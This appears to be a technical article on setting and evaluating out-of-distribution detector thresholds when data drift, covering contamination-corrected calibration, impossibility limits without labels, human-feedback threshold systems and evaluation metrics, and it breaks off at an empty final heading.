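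An overestimate of π is safe only because of the way CDC uses it. An engineer who is sure that the detector catches every outlier could instead flag a share π + α(1 − π) of the stream, which gives an FPR of exactly α. For π = 5%, this share is 14.5% and would recover all the lost detections. But with the inflated estimate of 24%, the formula gives 31.6%. Only 5% of the stream are outliers, so the FPR would be 26.6/95, or 28%, which is worse than most stale thresholds.

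The estimate is on average at least π if

(1 − π)d ≥ πh

Balachandran calls this condition (A2). In the example, it holds even for h = 1, when every outlier has a p-value above 0.5, because 0.095 is more than 0.05. With that much drift, it would hold for any outliers up to a contamination of about 9%.

It fails in several ordinary situations:

- ID inputs haven't drifted, and some outliers resemble ordinary ID inputs. Then d is zero and h isn't.
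- Drift lowers the ID scores, as the sharper camera did. Then d is negative, and the condition fails even for outliers with extremely high scores. Balachandran describes the condition as automatic for outliers far from the ID data, which is true only as long as ID scores haven't fallen.
- Drift widens the spread of the scores but leaves their median where it was, as in the earlier normal example where the FPR nearly doubled. Half of the ID scores still lie below the old median, so d is zero at λ = 0.5 and the estimate gets no upward push.

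The damage is still limited. Since π̂_up can't be negative, the bound in the last step of the proof never exceeds α/(1 − π), the same as for the plain stream quantile. That is 10.5% for π = 5% and 20% for π = 50%. The FPR can exceed α only if outliers also cross the threshold less often than ID inputs do. If outliers score like ID inputs, the detector flags both at the same rate, which is at most α. But outliers can score lower than ID inputs. One of the 110 voice generators in the later dataset of Niekurzak and colleagues produced recordings that the detector tended to rank below genuine speech.

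An engineer can't check (A2) on unlabelled data, because drift and contamination can produce identical streams. Even without drift, π would be unknown. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) considered a clean sample and a contaminated one with the same ID distribution in both. They showed that even with unlimited data, one can relabel some of the ID part of the mixture as outliers without changing anything observable, so the data fit every larger value of π, up to 100%. They constructed lower confidence bounds on π that hold for any distributions, but proved that no useful upper bound holds for all continuous distributions. CDC needs an upper bound, so it has to assume something about the outliers or about π.

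### Fixing the contamination limit in advance

The engineer can instead choose a maximum contamination π_max that the system is designed to handle and use it in place of π̂_up. The proof then holds for every π up to π_max, with no assumption about outliers or the direction of drift. The stale reference set is no longer needed, since CDC uses it only to estimate π.

In the worked example, π_max = 10% would let the detector flag 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.022, or 6.8%, of the stream. The estimated version flags 5.0%, so here the fixed limit loses fewer detections, and it also needs fewer assumptions. Any limit below 28.3% would also lose fewer detections than the estimated version. If the true contamination π exceeds π_max, the guarantee weakens gradually. With π_max = 10% and π = 20%, for example, the FPR is at most 0.09/0.8, or 11.3%. Balachandran regards the fixed limit as the primary form of his guarantee,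 although he used the estimate in his experiments.

There is a precedent in Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*. They also start from a clean sample, an unlabelled contaminated one and an upper limit on π, which they suggest taking from domain knowledge, earlier data or an inspection of some inputs. But they guarantee the TPR. Writing F_mix, F_ID and F_OOD for the CDFs of the scores, they recover the outliers' distribution by subtraction:

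F_OOD = (F_mix − (1 − π)F_ID) / π

To catch 95% of outliers, they place the threshold where F_OOD reaches 5%, or a little lower to allow for sampling error. The overlap of the two distributions then determines the FPR. Because the subtraction divides by π, it magnifies errors in the two measured CDFs when outliers are rare. The sample size that their theorem requires grows as 1/(ε²π²), where ε is the allowed error in the TPR. For π = 5%, ε = 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.3 million scores in each sample. The clean sample must also match current ID inputs, because after drift the subtraction would count the change in ID scores as part of the outliers' distribution.

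### Windows that arrive in bursts

Inputs close together in time often resemble each other. A camera may photograph the same deer a hundred times in an hour, and the scores for those photographs carry much less information than a hundred scores from different days.

Balachandran extends the proof to windows made of independent blocks, with any amount of dependence inside a block. If the blocks have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the effective window size is n² divided by the sum of the squared lengths. For 4,000 scores in blocks of 100, the effective size is 40 and his corrected margin is about 0.41. That is about four times α = 10%, so the corrected CDC would flag nothing. By the same formula, a window with blocks of 100 needs roughly 120,000 scores before CDC flags anything at this α.

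The blocks themselves must be independent. If fog raises the scores of every photograph in the window, collecting more blocks during the fog doesn't average out its effect.

He calls the correction deliberately loose and omits it from his experiments, where CDC kept the FPR below α on bursty streams too. However, his bursts are runs of outliers, which usually raise the threshold when they enter the window. This lowers the FPR, but the detector misses more outliers. The FPR is at risk when a window full of similar ID inputs with low scores, such as a week of clear close-ups of deer, is followed by a more ordinary week.

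### The cost in missed outliers

CDC flags less of the stream than the plain quantile does, so its maximum TPR is lower. Suppose there is no drift, every outlier has a p-value below 0.5, and n, α and η are as before. At π = 10%, CDC flags 6.4% of the stream, so its TPR can't exceed 64%. The maximum falls to 27% at π = 20% and 4.8% at π = 50%. For the plain quantile, the maximums are 100%, 50% and 20%. These limits apply even to a detector that ranks every outlier above every ID input. With a threshold set on known current ID data, such a detector could catch every outlier.

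The budget matters less when outliers are rare. At π = 1%, the detector could flag every outlier and still have most of its flags left, and any loss comes from outliers whose scores fall between the ideal threshold and the one CDC sets. Balachandran bounds that loss by

(ratio of densities) × (απ̂_up + (1 − α)π + 2ε_n)

The bracket is the largest possible difference between the share of the stream below CDC's threshold and the share below the ideal threshold. The ratio converts this difference into missed outliers. It is the highest density of outlier scores between the two thresholds divided by the lowest density of stream scores there.

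In the worked example, the bracket is 0.117. If the ratio is 1, CDC catches at most 11.7 percentage points fewer outliers than the ideal threshold. If the outliers cluster just above the ideal threshold and the ratio is 9, the bound exceeds 100 points and is uninformative. Without drift, the bracket shrinks to zero as outliers become rarer and windows larger. With drift, it stays above zero however much data arrives, because drift keeps inflating π̂. In the example, this leaves a bound of 2 points times the ratio.

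### How large the window must be

The sampling margins set a minimum window size. With no drift and no outliers, π̂ is about zero, and the flagged share is

α(1 − 2√(ln(2/η)/(2n))) − ε_n

For η = 0.05 and α = 10%, this is positive only with more than about 290 scores. At α = 1%, the minimum is about 19,000, so the detector would flag nothing with the worked example's window of 4,000. Drift raises the minimum further, to about 490 at α = 10% with the example's estimate of 24%.

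Strict levels need so much data because the margin ε_n is the same for every quantile, while the sampling error is much smaller in the tail. In a window of 4,000 independent scores, the share above the stream's true 99th percentile has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, but CDC allows 2.2 points.

A bound for a single quantile needs far fewer scores, and it is enough when the contamination limit is fixed in advance, because the quantile level then doesn't depend on the window. The probability that none of n independent scores falls in the top 1% of the stream's distribution is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 2.5% at n = 368. The highest of 368 scores is therefore a threshold that, with 97.5% confidence, flags at most 1% of the stream. On average it would flag about 0.3%, and a larger window would allow a threshold that flags closer to 1%.

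## The limit without labels, and what a few labels add

Both the plain stream quantile and CDC miss outliers that a threshold set on known ID data would catch. A better method could catch some of them, but not all. Balachandran proves a limit for every method that relies only on unlabelled scores. His proof uses two situations that produce the same scores but need different thresholds.

### Two worlds with the same stream

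Suppose the staff of the nature reserve set their threshold at α = 10%. Of every 1,000 new photographs, 145 now score above it, up from 100.

In world A, there are no cars, but fog has made the scores of 50 of the 1,000 animals drift upward. Those 50 scores now have exactly the distribution that the top tenth of animal scores used to have, so they all exceed the threshold. The other 950 animals score as before, so 95 of them also exceed it, and all 145 alarms are false.

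In world B, the animals' scores haven't changed. There are 950 animals, of which 95 exceed the threshold, and 50 cars. The cars' scores have exactly the same distribution as those of the top-scoring tenth of the animals, so all 50 cars exceed the threshold too.

In both worlds, 95% of the stream's scores follow the old ID distribution, and the other 5% are extra scores from the top tenth of that distribution. The reference set is also the same, because the staff collected it before anything changed. A method that uses only these scores must therefore set its threshold the same way in both worlds, and collecting more photographs doesn't help.

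In world A, an FPR of 10% allows the method to flag 100 of the 1,000 photographs, so the threshold has to rise until 45 of the 145 pass. In world B, the same threshold lets 45 of the 145 pass. Cars and animals in this range have the same score distribution, so the method flags the same share of each and catches 100/145, or 69%, of the cars.

The general formula follows from the same count. Let t be the share of outliers that the method flags in world B. In world A, a share π of the ID inputs have scores distributed like those outliers. So do a share α of the remaining 1 − π, because they form the old upper tail. The method flags a share t of all of these, and possibly other inputs too, so

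FPR in world A ≥ t × (π + α(1 − π))

If the FPR in world A is at most α, then t, the TPR in world B, is at most

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

The denominator is the FPR that the old threshold would have in world A. For α = 10%, the values are:

| Share π | FPR of the old threshold in world A | Highest TPR in world B, κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.917 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.690 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.526 |
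| 50% | 55.0% | 0.182 |

If drift of this kind would double the FPR, a method that guards against it can guarantee catching at most half of the outliers that resemble the drifted data. The theorem also covers methods that involve chance. If a method keeps the FPR at or below α in world A with 95% probability, its TPR in world B is at most κ with at least 95% probability.

The problem is that staff can't tell from the scores which world they are in, not that the detector ranks poorly. In world B, the detector has an AUROC of 0.95, and staff who knew that the animals hadn't changed would leave the threshold alone and catch every car at an FPR of 10%.

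With enough data, the plain stream quantile reaches the ceiling, since it flags exactly 10% of the stream in either world. CDC estimates π at about 5% in both worlds. With a window of 4,000 scores and the same margins as before, it flags 6.9% of the stream and catches about 48% of the cars, 21 points below the ceiling. Balachandran thinks a rival method with the same guarantee could beat CDC by at most a few points in such cases, but he bases this on CDC's results with much easier outliers.

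### What the limit does not rule out

A method can exceed κ when outliers are easy to separate. If all 50 cars scored above every animal, the plain stream quantile would catch all of them at π = 5% and still have an FPR of 10% in world A. This is consistent with the 69% ceiling, which applies to cars that score like the animals' top tenth.

A looser limit applies to all outliers. Any stream could consist entirely of drifted ID inputs, so a label-free method that keeps the FPR at or below α under every possible drift can never flag more than a share α of any stream. Its TPR is therefore at most α/π, the same limit that the plain stream quantile has.

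Methods that assume something about the drift can do better. The median rule that Niekurzak and colleagues tested assumes that drift only shifts or stretches the ID scores. With normally distributed scores and π = 5%, the rule would catch 76% of the cars in world B. In world A, where the assumption is false because only the upper tail grew, its FPR would be 11.1%. Despite the theorem, such a method is reasonable if its users state the assumption and have grounds for it. Those grounds can come from outside the stream, such as a maintenance log showing that nobody has touched the camera.

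The theorem also takes the scoring function as given. Photos of a deer in fog and of a car can get the same score, but since the images differ, another scoring function might separate them.

The plain stream quantile keeps the FPR at or below 10% in both worlds without any assumption. So, for false positives, the theorem doesn't support Balachandran's stronger conclusion that every label-free method needs some assumption to separate the two worlds. Condition (A2) also holds in both worlds, although he says it fails for this pair, because scores in the old top tenth have p-values far below 0.5.

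### Related limits

Balachandran traces the two-world argument to Peter Huber's 1965 paper on a robust version of the probability ratio test. Huber wanted a test between two hypotheses that would still work if a small share of the data came from another source. He looked for the least favourable pair, the two permitted distributions that are hardest to tell apart, because a test that works for that pair works for every other pair. In the two-world argument, the least favourable pair is impossible to tell apart.

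The other precursor is the relabelling argument in Blanchard, Lee and Scott's 2010 work on semi-supervised novelty detection. In their setting, ID inputs don't drift, so a clean sample still represents current ID scores. The staff could then rule out world A, because the stream has 145 scores above the threshold where pure ID data would have about 100, so some of them must be outliers. If ID inputs can drift, the staff can't conclude this, because drift could also explain the surplus.

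Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that, even if ID inputs never change, OOD detection isn't learnable unless one restricts what the outliers may look like. The two-world theorem instead applies to a finished detector, even a good one, and limits how well anyone can set its threshold without labels.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for prediction sets that must contain the true label for at least, say, 90% of the inputs in each class. The limit holds even if a method can examine the new inputs. Suppose 10% of the reserve's photographs are taken at night, and daytime foxes make up another 10%. Without labels, the method can't tell whether none of the night photographs show a fox or all of them do. If all of them do, half of all foxes appear at night. To miss at most a tenth of foxes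 overall, the method must therefore put "fox" in the set for at least 80% of night photographs. If there are no foxes at night, every one of those entries is wrong. The lack of labels thus leads to larger prediction sets, whereas it would make an OOD detector miss more outliers.

### How labels break the tie

A person who looks at the photographs can tell the two worlds apart quickly. In world A, all 145 photographs above the old threshold show animals, while in world B, 50 of the 145, or 34%, show cars. If the staff open eight at random in world B, they have about a 3% chance of seeing no car. With π = 1%, cars make up only 9% of the photographs above the threshold, and the staff would need to open 32 to bring that chance below 5%.

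Real streams can contain both drift and outliers, so finding a car doesn't prove that the animals' scores are unchanged. The staff need to estimate the FPR itself, which they can do by checking every flagged photograph and a random fifth of the accepted ones. In world B, 145 of 1,000 photographs are flagged, and the staff find that 95 are animals and 50 are cars. They also check 171 of the 855 accepted photographs and find only animals. Each of those 171 represents five accepted photographs, so the estimated FPR is 95/(95 + 855), or 10%. In world A, all 145 flagged photographs are animals, so the estimate is 145/(145 + 855), or 14.5%.

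Checking accepted photographs changes this estimate very little when outliers are rare, because nearly all accepted inputs are ID. A team that already reviews every alarm can therefore estimate its FPR with almost no extra work, and can raise the threshold using the labels it has. To lower the threshold, it needs labels for accepted inputs. Those labels also reveal outliers that the detector misses.

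### Thresholds set with human feedback

Vishwakarma and colleagues built a system around reviews of this kind, but it controls the miss rate, the share of outliers that the detector accepts (their "FPR"). The system aims to keep the miss rate at or below a limit, 5% in the experiments, while sending as few ID inputs as possible to a human expert. With the scores reversed so that larger means stranger, it works as follows:

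1. Start with a threshold so low that the detector flags every input.
2. Send every flagged input to the expert, who labels it ID or OOD.
3. Send each accepted input to the expert with a small probability p, which was 20% in the experiments.
4. After each input, estimate the miss rate at every candidate threshold from the outliers found so far. An outlier found by a spot check in step 3 counts 1/p times, because it stands for others that nobody checked.
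5. Move the threshold to the highest value at which the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin is at most the limit.

For example, if the expert has found 190 outliers among flagged inputs and two in spot checks, those two represent about ten missed outliers. The estimated miss rate at the current threshold is then about 10/200, or 5%. Adding the safety margin puts the estimate above a 5% limit, so the threshold has to be lowered.

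The safety margin is

ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] )

where N is the number of outliers found, L is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The factor c equals 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of the outliers that came from spot checks. It is 1 if there are none. With p = 20% and β = 5%, it is 2.2, which makes the margin about half as large again, because a few heavily weighted outliers make the estimate noisier.

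The system checks its estimate after every input, so an ordinary confidence interval that fails 5% of the time at any one moment would almost certainly fail at some point. Earlier thresholds also decide which inputs the expert sees, so the labelled outliers aren't independent draws. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use a bound based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which limits how far a running average can stray over all times at once. Their bound also holds at all candidate thresholds.

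The proven margin is very conservative. With a thousand candidate thresholds, δ = 20% and c = 1, it falls to 5% only after the expert has found about 16,600 outliers. In their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues kept the form of the bound but used smaller constants, chosen by simulating coin tosses so that the bound failed less than 5% of the time, and the proof doesn't cover those results.

They tested how long the system takes on simulated scores, with ID and OOD scores drawn from two overlapping normal distributions. The table gives averages over ten runs:

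| Outliers in the stream | Inputs before the first usable threshold | Inputs until the miss rate is within 2.5 points of the limit | Inputs until it is within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 | 40,240 |

In every row, the second column times the share of outliers is about 354. The system needs about 354 outliers before its margin is small enough, and the expert labels every input until then. When outliers are rare, most of these labels go to ID inputs. The last two columns are less certain because the runs varied widely. With 20% outliers, the standard deviation of the time to come within 1 point was almost as large as the average.

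For these simulated scores, a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 10.9% of outliers. To accept only 5% of outliers, the threshold has to flag 10.9% of ID inputs instead of 5%, so even a perfectly tuned system sends about twice as many ID inputs to the expert.

### When conditions change

The miss rate depends only on the outliers, so the guarantee still holds when the ID inputs drift. But the system doesn't limit false alarms. If a softer lens raises the animals' scores, the threshold for a 5% miss rate stays the same, so more animals score above it and the expert has to look at more of them. The expert's labels could also be used to control the FPR, though a single threshold can't always satisfy limits on both errors.

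A change in the outliers does affect the guarantee. In one simulation, Vishwakarma and colleagues moved the average outlier score closer to the ID scores after 50,000 inputs. If the threshold stayed at the ideal value for the old outliers, the miss rate would rise from 5% to 8.2%. Their basic system adapted slowly because its estimate still included thousands of old outliers. Using only the most recent 5,000 or 10,000 outliers sped it up. When outliers make up 20% of the stream, 5,000 of them take 25,000 inputs to arrive, so even the smaller window is slow by most standards.

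The system also concludes that the outliers have changed if the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeds the limit. In a cautious version, it then empties its window and sends every input to the expert again. With a window of 5,000 outliers, the system detected the change sooner, but the margin stayed too wide for the threshold to get close to the best value. A window of 10,000 was a better compromise.

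A good threshold can't make up for a score that ranks the new outliers poorly. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore update the score as well. They train a small neural network on stored ID data and the outliers the expert has found, then set its threshold with the same kind of estimate and margin. They update the network after every 100 new outliers at first, then less often. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes a check on how many stored ID inputs it accepts.

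The margin must now be wider because it has to hold for every version of the score. In their experiments, Yamada and colleagues multiplied the earlier working margin by 1.3, so the system needs about 1.7 times as many outliers to reach the same precision. This system started more slowly than the fixed-score system but later overtook it. On CIFAR-10, starting from a standard logit-based score, it eventually accepted over 40% more ID inputs than the fixed-score system while missing less than 5% of outliers.

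Its results were mixed when the outliers changed. When they switched from images unlike CIFAR-10, such as digits and textures, to images that resembled it, the miss rate temporarily exceeded 5%. The reverse switch did not push the rate above that limit. When the outliers switched from photographs of places to CIFAR-100 images, the adaptive score at first missed more of them than a fixed score did, because it had adapted to the old ones. It then recovered quickly and accepted more ID inputs than the fixed score.

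Yamada and colleagues assume that the expert never makes a mistake, and they prove their guarantee only for outliers that don't change. They didn't test changes in noise or resolution, which are typical of the drift that makes a threshold outdated. Their limit on missed outliers would still hold under such drift. But the network learns what ID inputs look like from stored data, so after a change of camera it could send many ordinary photographs to the expert.

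### How many labels each guarantee needs

Han and colleagues calculated how many labels prediction sets need after a distribution shift. The answer depends on the guarantee:

- A method needs no labels to include the true label often enough, because it can return every possible label.
- It needs some labels in each class before it can leave anything out. For 60 classes, 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence in all of them together, their procedure needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total.
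- To put every class's threshold within ε of the best value, it needs a number of labels per class that grows as ln K/ε², where K is the number of classes. They prove that no procedure with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate. Halving the allowed error therefore takes about four times as many labels.

These counts assume that someone can choose how many inputs to label from each class. If inputs are labeled at random, rare classes gain labels slowly. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. The procedure needed 91 labels per class. When the random labels averaged 91 per class, 59% of the classes still had no usable threshold.

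The same reasoning applies to an OOD detector that has to control its FPR, with ID inputs as the only class. With α = 10%, it needs these numbers of current inputs that a person has confirmed as ID:

| Guarantee | Labelled ID inputs |
|---|---|
| FPR at most 10%, but the detector may flag nothing | 0 |
| FPR at most 10% on average over possible samples, and the detector can flag something | 9 |
| FPR at most 10% with 95% confidence, and the detector can flag something | 29 |
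| FPR between 8% and 12% with 95% confidence | about 860 |
| FPR between 9% and 11% with 95% confidence | about 3,500 |

With nine labels, the conformal rule flags an input only if it scores above all nine labelled inputs, as one new ID input in ten does on average. The figure of 29 labels comes from the calculation that gave a window of 368 scores at α = 1%, and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, just under the permitted 5%. Using the highest of the 29 scores as the threshold is cautious, since the average FPR is then only 3.3%. The last two rows use the normal approximation to the sampling error.

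When outliers are rare, limiting the FPR takes far fewer labels than limiting the miss rate. If 2.5% of the stream are outliers, about 30 random labels will usually include the 29 ID inputs needed to limit the FPR. It takes 59 labelled outliers to give a one-off guarantee, again with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 5% of outliers, and finding them takes about 2,400 random labels. The feedback system needed 14,167 labels in the same conditions, partly because its margin has to hold at all times.

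Thresholds set from a few new labels can still be worse than thresholds set from many old ones. Han and colleagues compared them on videos of 60 kinds of human action, where the new videos showed different people. They measured coverage in the six classes where it was lowest. Thresholds from the old data averaged 79.3%, against a target of 90%. Thresholds from 19 new labels per class averaged only 75.7%, and it took about 42 per class to match the old thresholds. With 19 labels, sampling error lowered coverage more than the change of people did. For an OOD detector, a small labelled sample may therefore be enough to show that the old threshold's FPR is badly wrong, but too small to set a more accurate threshold.

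## How recalibration under drift is measured

In an experiment, the researcher knows which inputs are ID, so they can check an old threshold just by counting how many of those inputs it flags as OOD. The standard OOD metrics don't include this count.

### Why the usual metrics miss the failure

The AUROC summarizes how well a detector ranks inputs across all thresholds, so it can be high even if the detector does badly at the threshold in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot break its safety rules, with ordinary prompts as the ID inputs. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 11.4% of that family at an FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it would have caught all of it.

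To measure the FPR at a TPR of 95%, the evaluator sets a new threshold for each test at the score that 95% of the outliers exceed. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and outlier scores have mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. The threshold is then 1.36 and the FPR is 8.8%. If drift adds 0.43 to every score, the threshold rises to 1.79 and the FPR is still 8.8%. But an engineer who fixed a threshold of 1.28 before the drift now has an FPR of nearly 20%.

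Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a running system needs one threshold for every kind of outlier. They tested ODIN, a detector based on an adjusted maximum softmax probability, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and three collections of outliers. They first fitted a separate threshold to each collection, setting it where the FPR equals the miss rate. They then used a single threshold with an FPR of 5% for all three.

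| Outliers | FPR and miss rate, fitted threshold | Miss rate, single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18.5% | 50.9% |

The single threshold is more realistic, and it shows how badly the detector handles house numbers. But it doesn't test for drift, because its FPR on the ID test images is 5% by construction. Measuring drift requires setting the threshold on ID data collected before the test data.

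### Two threshold-aware alternatives

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the FPR and the miss rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. A detector that gives every ID input 0 and every outlier 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that can't tell them apart has an AUTC of 0.5. A wider gap between ID and outlier scores gives a lower, and so better, AUTC, because a threshold inside such a gap can be slightly off without causing errors. In one of their invented examples, the model with the better AUROC (99.0% against 98.5%) has the worse AUTC (27.1% against 20.9%).

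The two areas have a simple meaning. An ID input with a score of 0.3 is a false positive at every threshold below 0.3, which is 30% of the range. The area under the FPR curve is therefore the mean ID score. By the same argument, the area under the miss-rate curve is 1 minus the mean outlier score, so

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean outlier score) / 2

The AUTC doesn't depend on any particular threshold. If drift spreads the ID scores more widely around the same mean, the AUTC doesn't change, even though the FPR at a fixed threshold can double. Squaring every score changes the AUTC but not the ranking. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to rescaling and recommend also reporting the FPR and miss rate at a fixed threshold.

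Novello and colleagues address a different problem, the limited number of ID test inputs. Their conformal FPR is an upper bound that holds at every threshold at once with a chosen probability, 1 − δ. The simplest version adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the measured FPR, where n is the number of ID inputs. For n = 500 and δ = 5%, this adds 6.1 points, so a measured FPR of 10% becomes 16.1%. (For a single threshold fixed in advance, an ordinary binomial bound gives about 12.5%.)

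They prefer a tighter version computed by simulation. With δ = 1%, it raised the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR at 95% TPR from 34.5% to 36.7% on a CIFAR-10 benchmark with outliers similar to the ID images. They also redraw the ROC curve with the corrected FPR to get a conformal AUROC, which is usually one or two points below the ordinary one.

The correction accounts for sampling error but not drift, so if the ID test inputs predate the drift, it gives a cautious estimate of the old FPR. It also doesn't adjust the TPR, although a test with few outliers may estimate the TPR less precisely than the FPR.

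### Measures for old and reset thresholds

Studies of recalibration run the same methods under many combinations of conditions, and each run under one combination is called a cell. They often include an oracle, a comparison detector calibrated on known current ID data. Balachandran uses the first four measures below. The last, which applies to prediction sets, comes from Yilmaz and Heckel's *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* (2022).

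| Measure | Calculation | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Realised FPR | Flagged ID inputs divided by all ID inputs in the cell | α |
| Inflation | Realised FPR divided by α | 1 |
| Pass rate | Share of cells with a realised FPR of at most 1.1α | 100% |
| TPR retention | TPR divided by the oracle's TPR in the same cell | 100% |
| Coverage gap | Target coverage minus actual coverage | 0 |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If the FPR is 2% in half the cells and 18% in the other half, the mean inflation at α = 10% is exactly 1. The same can happen within a cell if a moving threshold is too low for the first half of the stream and too high for the second. Inflation also depends on α. In the earlier example with a wider spread of ID scores, it was far larger when α was small.

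The pass rate is based on the measured FPR, which varies by chance around the true FPR. Suppose each cell has 500 ID inputs and the detector's true FPR is exactly the target, α = 10%. The detector flags 50 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7, and flags more than 55 about 20% of the time. A perfectly calibrated detector would therefore fail the 1.1α test in about one cell out of five. Reducing this to one in twenty requires about 2,400 ID inputs per cell.

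The highest FPR in a large experiment is even more sensitive to chance. If the true FPR is 10%, the highest among 3,840 cells of 500 ID inputs each would typically be about 15%. Balachandran ran a detector at α = 10% with a reference set of held-out current ID data. Its FPR averaged 9.9% over 3,840 cells, but exceeded 10% in 44% of them and reached 15.8% in one.

The reference set also adds sampling error. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for α = 5% from only 200 prompts. They calculated that the measured FPR could reach about 9% by chance (a one-sided 95% bound) without any change in the prompts. They compared the observed rates with this bound instead of with 5%, and also accounted for multiple comparisons.

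A detector can pass easily by flagging very little. One that flags nothing passes every cell, and one with a true FPR of 4% would almost never exceed 11% on 500 ID inputs. Passing only the cells with an FPR between, say, 8% and 12% would also count a threshold that is too high as an error.

Yilmaz and Heckel judge recalibration by how much it reduces the coverage gap, but a method could close the gap by putting every label in every prediction set. The size of the sets therefore matters as much as the TPR does for a detector. In one of their examples, sets calibrated to contain the right label for 90% of photographs did so for only 64% of sketches of the same kinds of object. This is a gap of 26 points, and the error rate rose from 10% to 36%, an inflation of 3.6. Two other methods that produce smaller sets had a coverage of only 38%.

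### What TPR retention mixes together

Retention is unstable when the oracle catches few outliers. A stream of 2,000 inputs with π = 1% contains 20 outliers. One more or one fewer detection by a method changes its retention by 5.6 points if the oracle catches 18 outliers, and by 50 points if the oracle catches two. In both cases, the difference between the method's TPR and the oracle's changes by 5 points.

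In 14% of Balachandran's cells with π = 1%, CDC's TPR equalled or exceeded the oracle's. He attributes this to the oracle's small TPRs in those cells. If both thresholds were fixed, the detector with the higher one couldn't catch more outliers on the same inputs. But CDC's threshold moves, so it may happen to be low when the few outliers arrive.

Retention also combines losses from a misplaced threshold with losses from a weaker score. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and outlier scores have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An oracle with an FPR of 10% catches 76% of outliers. Method A uses the same scores but sets its threshold too high, so its FPR is 4.2% and its TPR is 61%. Method B keeps the FPR at 10% but weakens the score, reducing the outlier mean to 1.55. Its TPR is also 61%. Both methods have a retention of 79%, but lowering A's threshold to the oracle's would recover its lost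 detections, whereas lowering B's would push its FPR above 10%.

Comparing TPRs at the same realised FPR separates how well a method ranks outliers above inliers from where it puts the threshold. At an FPR of 10%, A detects 76% of outliers and B detects 61%. Methods that only move the threshold, such as CDC, rank inputs in the same order as the oracle, so any difference between them comes from where they put the threshold.

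Two methods with the same nominal level can have different realised FPRs, so comparing their TPRs at that level can be misleading. Balachandran compared two versions of a self-updating detector, both with α = 10%, and one caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer outliers. But their mean realised FPRs were 5.7% and 9.9%. When he halved α for the version with the 9.9% FPR, the mean TPRs were almost identical, at 62.6% and 62.3%.

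### Building a grid of conditions

Balachandran's grid starts from 96 settings, each combining an encoder, an ID dataset and an outlier dataset. One setting might use an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers. He kept only settings where the original score had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.995, to leave room for harm or improvement. For each setting, he varied the contamination (1%, 5%, 10% or 50%), the arrival order (random or in bursts) and the random seed. The recalibration experiments have 2,304 cells, which works out to three seeds per combination.

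He counts a cell as drift-affected if the static threshold's realised FPR is at least 1.2α, or 12%. His main results use the drift-affected cells with contamination π of at most 10%. Of the 1,728 cells in that range, 1,695 qualify. Almost every cell in the range has upward drift.

This grid doesn't vary the drift directly. Contamination, arrival order, seed and the choice of outliers don't change the distribution of ID inputs, so the drift is whatever difference exists between training and test scores for a given encoder and ID dataset. A grid built to test recalibration would also vary the kind, size and direction of the drift, for instance by blurring or sharpening the ID images by set amounts. It would then include cases where CDC's estimate of contamination can be too low, such as when ID scores fall or when outliers resemble undrifted ID inputs.

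Selecting cells by their measured FPR can also exaggerate the problem. With 500 ID inputs and no drift, a static threshold with a true FPR of 10% has about an 8% chance of a measured FPR of 12% or more. Cells selected for reaching 12% would have an average measured FPR of about 12.5%, although their true FPR is 10%. Using half of the ID inputs to select cells and the other half to measure the FPR removes this bias. The bias matters little when the static FPR averages 19.4%, as in Balachandran's experiments, but it could matter a great deal when drift is mild.

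### How much a perfect pass rate proves

CDC passed the 1.1α test in all 1,695 cells. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent cells is (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

| Independent cells, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,695 | 0.18% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 22% |

The first row doesn't apply, because the cells aren't independent. Cells from one setting share their encoder and datasets, so if CDC works for one seed, it will probably work for the others. Treating each setting as a single observation gives the second row.

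Even that may be too generous, since many settings share their ID data. All the text settings, for example, use the same film reviews as ID inputs and differ only in their outliers. A static threshold's FPR depends only on the ID inputs, so these settings test much the same drift several times. If the 96 settings amounted to only 12 independent kinds of drift, a failure rate as high as 22% would be compatible with a perfect record. The bounds also apply only to conditions like those in the grid, so results from cells with upward drift can't show how often a method fails when scores fall.

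### What a sound report contains

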